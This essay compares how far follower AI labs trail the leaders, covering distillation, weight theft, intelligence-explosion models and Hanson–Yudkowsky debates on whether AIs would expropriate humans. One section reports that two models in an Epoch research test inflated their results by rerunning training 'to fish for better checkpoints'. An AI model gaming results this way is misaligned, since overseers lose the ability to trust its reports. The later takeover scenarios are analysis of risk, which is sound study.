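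Only a few companies compete for first place. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In data published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 156 to 157, and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of three points is about two and a half months of progress. The uncertainty in each score is larger than these gaps, so the order could be wrong.

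These leads are much longer than the seven days in Yudkowsky's example of a local takeoff, but they matter less because AI capability doesn't yet grow fast enough to turn two months into an overwhelming advantage. Both of his lists would therefore predict small leads at this stage.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, mostly come from Chinese companies. Open-weight models and Chinese models aren't identical groups, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has released an open-weight one. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for both groups.

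| Followers | Measure | Time behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index, counting a follower as level unless the leader is significantly better | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index, requiring the follower to score higher | 6 months |
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
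| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Index of hacking and computer security skills | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is the most favourable to the followers. Over the same period the average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored just under 152 when it was released in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored over 153.

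The true gap may also be larger than any of these figures. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best publicly available American models in one comparison of web design and interface coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described developers as dazzled. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. But the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on the Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.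 In the autumn estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap is again six or seven months for security and furniture assembly, though neither measures general ability.

A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind closed models in computer security, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. On short tasks, it roughly matched a Claude model from February. But in April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 was still at the level from before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, also judged it significantly less capable at computer security tasks than the strongest closed American models.

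### Papers, news and staff

Leading AI companies now reveal less in their papers than they did when Google published the transformer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, and other leading companies have become similarly secretive. Epoch AI's data include an estimate of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, but none for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

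AI projects that trail the leaders publish more than the leaders do. DeepSeek, for example, has described several methods that save computing power, and the leaders can use them too. This is close to the arrangement Yudkowsky worried about in 2008, in which one project reads everything the others publish while publishing little itself. The leaders still release some research, so some information also reaches the followers.

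A leading AI project can reveal something valuable without explaining it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, but the results showed rivals that training models to reason this way was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1.

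But a method can be slow to copy even when others know it works. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also have to find out which of many possible methods works. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of that work.

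People who change jobs can shorten this search because they know which experiments failed as well as which succeeded. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but others move to the leading companies, especially from universities. The leaders pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for living costs. But The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a steep fall in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States. Nobody has measured how much know-how moves in either direction when people change jobs.

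### Open weights and theft

An open-weight release shares far more than a paper does. Anyone with suitable hardware can use all of the model's capabilities and train it further for a new purpose. They usually don't get the training data or the full method, so they can adapt the model but can't make its successor.

The supply of open models depends on the choices of a few companies. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by early 2026 Meta was moving towards closed ones, with plans to offer open versions eventually. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded. The strongest models remain closed, so open weights mainly spread abilities that the leading companies had some months earlier.

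These older abilities are good enough for many customers. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter isn't representative of all AI use, since most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through it. High use also doesn't show that the Chinese models are as capable as their competitors.

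Stealing the parameters of a closed model would give a follower the leader's current abilities at once. Even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on a single ordinary hard drive. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. Thefts of more closely guarded models are hard to count, because a company may not notice or report them. Even with enough chips to run the model, a thief would probably be behind again within months, once the leader had a better one.

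### Distillation

A follower can also learn from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, the follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. For reasoning models, the most useful answers include the steps as well as the result. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" isn't quite the right word for this, because it strictly means training on the probabilities that the first model gives to each possible next word, which most customers can't see.

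DeepSeek showed how well the method works by training other companies' open-weight models on answers from R1. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters got 73% on a difficult mathematics competition (R1 got 80%) and 62% on a set of advanced science questions (R1 got 72%). Small models learned much less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters got 29% and 34% on the same tests.

About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to distil R1 into a Qwen model. This is enough only because the Qwen models had already learned a great deal from their original training, for which Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens.

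In 2026 the leading American companies complained that rivals were distilling their models on a huge scale. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what can be enough for R1. Google has also long complained about distillation, according to *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that by July, American AI companies wanted Washington to regulate it.

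The companies complaining have a commercial interest in restricting cheaper competitors, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival's model improved. The investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks the benefit is substantial but limited. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong model into a nearly leading one, and that Chinese developers also have excellent researchers and plenty of computing power. The firm expects new enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies without stopping it.

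According to a guess in Epoch AI's essay, distillation makes a follower's computing power several times as effective. If it becomes three times as effective, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power can do about as well as it would with 30% and no distillation. Distillation helps much more with catching up than with overtaking, and a model trained this way may do well on familiar tests but worse on tasks that need broad knowledge. Its developers probably still have to do a lot of trial-and-error training themselves.

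Distillation weakens the argument that a company can sell a product and keep the method secret, because customers can use the answers they buy from an AI to train a competing AI. To prevent this completely, a company would have to stop selling its best model or sell it only to people it trusted.

### Two companies, one theorem

A case from October 2026 shows another way rivals can keep up with each other. It involves 3-SAT, a famous logic problem in which the task is to find a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Known methods were faster than trying every combination, but their running time still grew exponentially. Researchers had believed since 1999 that no method could avoid this, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

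On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal AI model had refuted the hypothesis. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery by Anthropic's model to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement could have revealed anything. Neither company had to copy the other, because each had a capable enough model and access to the same published mathematics. The identical announcement dates don't prove that they were exactly level, since one may have timed its announcement to match the other's.

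OpenAI published its paper on the result and a version of the proof that a computer can check, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof is unusually easy to share because it contains everything a reader needs to check it. By contrast, a rival might have to spend millions of dollars on computing power to check a new way of training AI.

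The companies also had little reason to keep this discovery secret. According to Voss, Anthropic's method is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ choices, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's methods offer no advantage on any problem that would fit in a computer's memory. Publishing brought the companies prestige without giving away any practical advantage. They might not have published if their models had found a much cheaper way to train AI.

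Everyone now has access to the theorem, but not to the internal models that both companies used to find it. A mathematician can't recreate those models by reading the finished proof.

### What stays with the leaders

Rivals can't distil a model without access to it. Epoch AI's May 2026 data, for instance, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind April's jump in hacking ability. Companies may have good safety reasons for limiting access, but doing so also gives rivals less to learn from.

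Public estimates of the gap between a leader and a follower are too small when the leader keeps its models private for longer than the follower does. If a leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equally good one six months after that, as soon as it is ready, the follower was nine months behind, not six. If the follower had also kept its model private for three months, the six-month estimate would be right.

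Computing power is harder to pass on because chips cost money, and each one can do only one job at a time. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

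China's main shortage is of advanced chips, since it has plenty of electricity. American export controls restrict both the chips China can buy and the equipment it can use to make its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) combines the number of chips each company makes with the performance of each chip, and estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Comparing single sites or chipmakers somewhat overstates the difference between countries, because Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad and use smuggled chips.

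Even so, Chinese models trail by less than their shortage of computing power would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about a year and a half behind if nothing else mattered. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Copying may explain much of the difference, but good original research may too, and the gap in the computing power used for individual models has often been smaller than tenfold.

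### How the 2008 predictions turned out

The 2023 article comparing Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions finds that Hanson was clearly more accurate about whether AI designs would converge and improvements would spread. That is hard to dispute for improvements in design, as long as humans are doing the research. A team can read about a better version of the transformer and build it, even if the inventors' code would be useless to them.

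What an AI has learned is harder to pass on directly, and readers of the article disagreed about who had been right. The article pointed out that developers routinely adapt networks trained for one purpose to serve another. They can also get a working mixture of two image generators by averaging their parameters, if both started as copies of the same trained model. But one reader replied that two language models could hardly exchange anything except by training on each other's output. Another thought that developers mostly retrained their models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

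Much of the exchange concerned whether the models need a common starting point. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to apples followed by one that responds to dogs, and a separately trained network has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging them position by position produces two units that respond equally to apples and dogs, so the combined network can't use them to tell the two apart. Copies of a single trained model usually keep their units in matching positions as they train further, so averaging can combine what each copy has learned. Experiments have shown this with both language and image models.

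One participant thought this requirement would rule out such sharing among most large language models, since rival companies train theirs separately. Others mentioned ways of joining different networks through extra connections, which developers had already used to link language models with image models. Another suggested that companies seldom link two language models because both are trained on much the same text, so linking them would add little.

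Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that separately trained AIs would store their knowledge in incompatible ways. He also predicted that relearning something from data would be easier for an AI than importing another AI's knowledge, and distillation works by such relearning. But he wrongly expected this to keep knowledge from spreading. He didn't foresee that one AI could write the data another learned from, in ordinary language that both could use.

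He also greatly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer could run a program about as intelligent as a person, if somebody knew how to write it. Hanson put more weight on hardware, and later developments supported his view. Leading models now need data centres that cost billions of dollars, so a small team can't secretly take the lead from a basement. But few of the people who could copy the leaders' methods can afford those data centres either.

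## Whether a lead can grow faster than rivals copy it

The best open-weight and Chinese models have lately been about half a year behind the leaders, while AI has improved quickly but fairly steadily. If AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI, the same delay could matter far more. A seven-day lead makes the leader about 3% more capable when capability doubles every six months, twice as capable when it doubles every week, and 128 times as capable when it doubles every day.

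If a leader's capability doubled daily, a rival would have to be less than a day behind to have more than half the leader's capability. Rivals could keep up only if copying also became much faster, or if they made similar progress themselves.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

As Yudkowsky pointed out about Engelbart's tools, speeding up a small part of the work does little for the whole. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about running a program on many processors at once. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *n* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes

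1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]

times as fast. Suppose AI does half of a project's research work ten times as fast as people did. The research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast, because people still do the other half at the old speed. If AI does 95% of the work ten times as fast, the research goes 6.9 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the limits are 2 times in the first case and 20 times in the second.

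Once AI is very fast, automating the last few per cent of research adds the most speed. If AI works a thousand times as fast as people, a project that has automated 95% of its research goes about 20 times as fast as before, and one that has automated 99% goes about 91 times as fast. Two projects that look almost equally automated could therefore progress at very different speeds, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument that a nearly identical design can have far less effect. However, the lead would last only until the rival automated the next few per cent of its research.

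Amdahl's law also assumes that the remaining work can't change. But a project might avoid some of its slow steps, for example by using cheap AI labour to choose experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

### A simple model of copying

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. A leader has capability *L* and a follower has capability *F*. Both improve through their own research, and the follower also copies:

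*L*′ = *gLᵖ*

*F*′ = *gFᵖ* + *s*(*L* − *F*)

Each left-hand side is how much capability rises per year. The pace of research is *g*, and the copying rate is *s*. If *p* is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in an intelligence explosion.

Let *r* be the follower's capability as a share of the leader's, *F*/*L*. When *p* is 1, the equations give

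*r*′ = *s*(1 − *r*).

The pace of research has dropped out. Any copying at all eventually brings the follower level, however fast the two are growing. When *p* is 2, the result is

*r*′ = (1 − *r*)(*s* − *gF*).

Here *gF* is the rate at which the follower would grow through its own research alone. The follower catches up while *gF* is below *s* and falls behind once it is above *s*. Faster research by the follower is a bad sign for it because the leader is growing faster still, by *g*(*L* − *F*). Copying adds *s*(*L* − *F*)/*F* to the follower's growth rate, which exactly offsets the leader's advantage when *gF* equals *s*.

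If copying alone would halve the gap every six months, *s* is about 1.39 a year, and capability growing at that rate doubles every six months. So the follower starts to fall behind when its own research would double its capability in less time than copying takes to halve the gap.

In the table's example, *p* is 2 and *s* is 1.39. The leader starts twice as capable as the follower, and its first doubling takes a year.

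| Leader's capability | Time taken by the latest doubling | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.0 |
| 2 | 12 months | 1.25 |
| 4 | 6 months | 1.22 |
| 8 | 3 months | 1.28 |
| 16 | 6 to 7 weeks | 1.4 |
| 32 | 3 weeks | 1.8 |
| 64 | 11 days | 2.4 |
| 128 | 6 days | 3.7 |
| 256 | 3 days | 6.1 |

The follower nearly catches up over the first 17 months, but growth becomes extremely fast shortly afterward, and within a few months the follower loses all the ground it gained. If real AI development were like this, a narrow gap between companies would be poor evidence about what would happen next. The equations also make capability infinite after 24 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the leader down before then.

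With *p* at 1, the model is too favorable to followers because it assumes they do research as well as the leader does. If a follower only copies, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at 1 + *h*/*d*, where *h* is the time copying takes to halve the gap and *d* is the time the leader's capability takes to double. If both are six months, the leader ends up twice as capable, or six months ahead. If capability starts to double every month and copying gets no faster, the leader ends up seven times as capable but less than three months ahead. A company that is catching up in time may therefore be falling further behind in capability.

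The model leaves out a lot. In it, the two projects have the same computing power, the leader never learns from the follower, and nobody steals a finished AI model. "Twice as capable" also has no agreed meaning. One rough substitute is software efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half as much computing power.

The most doubtful assumption is that the copying rate stays fixed. AI could help a follower read the leader's papers, work out how its products behave and test guesses about its methods. If copying sped up in proportion to research, the follower wouldn't have to fall behind. But copying could also slow down. If AIs did nearly all the leader's research, few people would know the details, so rivals and spies would have fewer people to recruit.

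### Whether progress would keep getting faster

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without new chips. It estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. This is a compromise between an estimate of eight months (range 5 to 14) for training language models and one of just under four months for running them. The shorter estimate probably overstates software progress, since it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

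To find out whether progress would accelerate, Forethought compares this pace with the growth of research effort. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubles every six months and research effort doubles every nine. Efficiency then doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort. If AIs did all the research, a doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The returns on reinvestment, *k*, would then be 1.5, and progress would accelerate, as it does in the model when *p* is above 1.

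Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so progress would accelerate. An AI that could do all AI research might then lead to dramatically better AIs within months. But Forethought measures effort mainly by the number of human researchers, and computing power for experiments has grown quickly too. If the extra computing power caused some of the improvement, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than this comparison suggests.

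A leader could also gain a large temporary advantage without any lasting acceleration. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. If the leader got a fourfold speed-up six months before its rival, its software would double four times in those six months and the rival's once, so its advantage would increase eightfold. Once the rival had automated its research too, both would grow at the same rate, and copying could start to close the gap again.

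Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the effect of new chips. It estimates that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AIs grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. If that growth continued, a developer with a six-month lead would have five times as much AI research effort as its rival. These figures extrapolate recent trends, and part of the growth depends on companies continuing to buy many more chips.

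So far, tests of AI capability show no clear sign of runaway growth. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. But Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so a new method may explain it. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Starting from the 137 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored that month, this line reaches 166 by October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that month in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The leaders were therefore close to the old trend and to each other. In the model, though, the leader and follower are also close together just before the leader pulls away.

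### How much AI research AIs can do

AIs already do much of the work of building AIs. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates neither model as "High" in its ability to improve AI. Anthropic said in June that no AI yet designs its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic also said, according to The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of the work. Those few decisions might still take up much of the time or determine most of the result.

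*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether an AI can make a real discovery by itself. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. It compared their results with SDPO, a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO recently, and neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

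GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the improvement that SDPO had brought, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Claude Fable 5's result at 2%, practically no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If researchers have to check everything an AI reports, that checking is work the AI doesn't speed up.

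Two newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that a follower can't yet give its AI a rival's paper and expect the full benefit. Human researchers would still have to help, so copying may not speed up as soon as AIs can read everything a leader publishes.

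*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on broader questions, the central ones from two unpublished papers. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days per question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged its work as if it were a submission to a leading conference.

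The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. It also used less than half its budget for the model. When other AIs criticised a draft, it mostly added caveats to its findings instead of designing better experiments.

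The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

AI does much better on tasks where a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which AI agents beat human experts, including at training a small language model as quickly as possible. Much AI research consists of tasks like this. If they are half of the work and AI makes them ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. That speedup is valuable, but a competitor half a year behind could survive it.

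The evidence may also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye found that recent models do far better at their task than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A leading company could therefore automate most of its research before outsiders had a reliable test that showed it.

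### Computing power and time for experiments

A project with millions of AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Forethought considers this one of two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The other is that training a new model can take months. If each generation took three months to train, the project could train only four a year, however quickly the AIs designed them.

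Better software could reduce both problems by making experiments and training more efficient. Suppose each generation took half as long to train as the one before. The first would take three months, the second six weeks and the third three weeks, so any number of generations would fit into six months. But a project that uses better software to train faster can't use the same improvement to train a larger model, so it would give up some of the gain in ability.

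A later Forethought model also keeps computing power fixed. Its results depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over, and on whether progress then accelerates or slows. Neither is known with any precision. Tests in the physical world would slow progress further. In a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk 2026), making each test take 100 times as long made the work take about 95 times as long, even when experiments were chosen perfectly.

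A shortage of computing power would slow the leader, giving followers more time to copy it. It would also make catching up harder, since a follower with a tenth of the chips could try fewer ideas even if it knew everything the leader knew. Computing limits therefore make a very sudden local gain less likely, but they may help a leader keep an advantage built up over years.

### Leads between countries

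Forethought's earlier question of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on similar mathematics. In ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times as large as another stays that way if both grow at the same rate. Advanced AI might make an economy's growth rate depend on its size, because more output would pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. In Forethought's equation, which is equivalent to the one above with *p* = 2, the larger economy grows faster and its share of total output approaches 100%.

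Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or group of allies would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that level through its lead in AI, and points out that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

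Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. American AI companies would want to sell their AIs' advice to factories abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are there. Many of the new robots would then be built in other countries, whose engineers could take them apart to copy them. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably still outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean forbidding its own companies to make very profitable sales.

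Sytsma's model shows how a country's lead could grow even without an intelligence explosion. It tracks the gaps between two groups of countries in AI quality, AI use and hardware. If quality and use didn't affect each other, the gaps in both would shrink as knowledge spreads and more firms adopt AI. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, and better AI encourages wider use. When there is enough hardware, the lead grows if the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds the product of the two rates at which the gaps shrink.

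For example, suppose both gaps would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, which makes the threshold 0.04. If the two effects each have a strength of 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up, but if each has a strength of 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen settings. In about a fifth of the runs, the two sides converged. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the leader's head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader was at least a hundred times as rich as the other side after twenty years. These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the settings, so they aren't probabilities. In more than 60% of the draws, a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing from the start, and these draws account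 for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Even the fastest copying in the range takes over two years to halve a gap in AI quality, compared with six months in the example above.

Comparisons between runs are more useful. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, but hardly changed how often the two sides diverged at all. Whether growth was self-reinforcing mattered much more than the length of the head start.

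Sytsma also let the follower try to slow the leader down once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures, which restricted the leader's chips and hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where AI progress wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of the cases where it was. A country that waits until a rival is clearly ahead may therefore act too late, though this conclusion also depends on the simplified model.

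### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company continued smaller-scale research while it worked to improve security and make its AI more likely to do what people intend. In a December response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

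That estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so it may be well off. But a six-week delay to one training run plausibly sets progress back by much less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the eventual model can use whatever they find. Release dates can therefore be misleading. If a rival released an equally good model during the delay, it might seem to have gained six weeks on Anthropic when its research had gained only a few days.

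How much those days matter depends on the speed of growth. When capability doubles every six months, a three-day delay leaves a leader about 1% less capable than it would have been. If capability doubled every day, the same delay would reduce it by a factor of eight. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Even if each wait delayed growth by the full two weeks, it would reduce capability by only about 5% at the slower rate, but by a factor of more than 16,000 at the faster one. A leader that wants to use some of its lead to make its AI safer therefore gives up far less capability by doing so before an intelligence explosion than during one.

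## Whether gains shared among AIs would reach people

People could fall far behind AIs even if no AI project fell far behind the others. Hanson expected AI developers to share most improvements, but Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that these improvements might not reach people. One AI could send another a better way of thinking as a file, but a human brain has no way to receive one, and its neurons fire only a couple of hundred times a second. People would then be in the position chimpanzees were in when humans outstripped them.

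Hanson accepted part of this. In a 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, he imagined that some people might live on as computer emulations, unproductive "ancients" on the margins of a far richer world. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether everyone else would leave the ancients in peace.

Yudkowsky compared people to a poor country whose laws keep foreign capital out. An investor could get past North Korea's border guards and open a convenience store, but would earn more from other investments. Even if AIs found a way to improve human brains, he thought they would probably earn more by improving another AI. Copying increases the difference, because installing one AI's improvement in a million identical AIs costs almost nothing, while doctors might have to treat each person separately.

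But once investors have used up the best opportunities, they move on to the next best. People who owned valuable land or shares could also pay for their own improvement, as patients now pay for surgery. Few North Koreans could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky's comparison fits best if people have nothing left to trade.

The barrier might also be removed. In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), the writer Guive Assadi asked why engineers couldn't keep upgrading humans as they upgrade AIs. The host, Daniel Filan, answered that engineers can record everything an AI learned from and inspect all its artificial neurons, which they can't do with a person. He agreed that an emulated person would have similar advantages, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

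Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, AIs that care about people for their own sake. If one cooperating AI in a million did, he thought that about a millionth of the universe would go to things people value. That would be at least a hundred thousand galaxies. But someone would first have to work out how to build such an AI, and the other 999,999 would have to let it keep its share.

### Would AIs respect people's property?

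In December 2008 Hanson argued that people cooperate on a large scale because institutions such as property rights make it worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought this left out conscience. In some failed states, he wrote, police routinely stop buses and demand bribes from the passengers, but police with no moral restraint at all would shoot the passengers and take everything. He thought a modern economy depends on most people keeping their agreements even when they could get away with cheating. AIs without a conscience, he argued, would gain a lot by agreeing to write "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system.

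Hanson replied that selfish creatures would have to spend more on policing, but not vastly more. AIs would still need law to settle disputes with each other, so they wouldn't want to threaten the "institutions they use to keep the peace among themselves". He also asked why an AI would be completely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed it to be friendly.

Yudkowsky answered that selfish humans would struggle to cooperate because they can't watch everyone who might betray them. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code, so AIs might need fewer of the institutions that people rely on. In 2013 he added that people might be left out of agreements among AIs because it is much harder to verify that a person will keep a promise than that an AI will. This advantage is smaller for today's AIs than he assumed, because researchers can read every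 parameter of a language model and still not reliably predict what it will do.

Hanson made his case more fully in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. If several groups join to rob another, each has to wonder whether it will be next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear of the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. He saw no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people to exterminate retirees, provided that the robots gained power gradually and lawfully and stayed well integrated into society. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommended that people and robots live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that alliances would include both. Hanson did not claim that people had nothing to fear.

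Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes a similar argument for letting AIs own property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide up all the property in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars by his estimate, but then no state's property would be safe. He also points to Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories, though a civil war was also destroying the economy.

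Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work, while people in this future might do none. AIs could agree to expropriate only those who produce nothing, and an AI that was still working would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replied that a working AI would feel threatened if it expected newer AIs to make it obsolete, because it would then be living off its savings too. His reply holds only if AIs keep improving and older ones are hard to upgrade.

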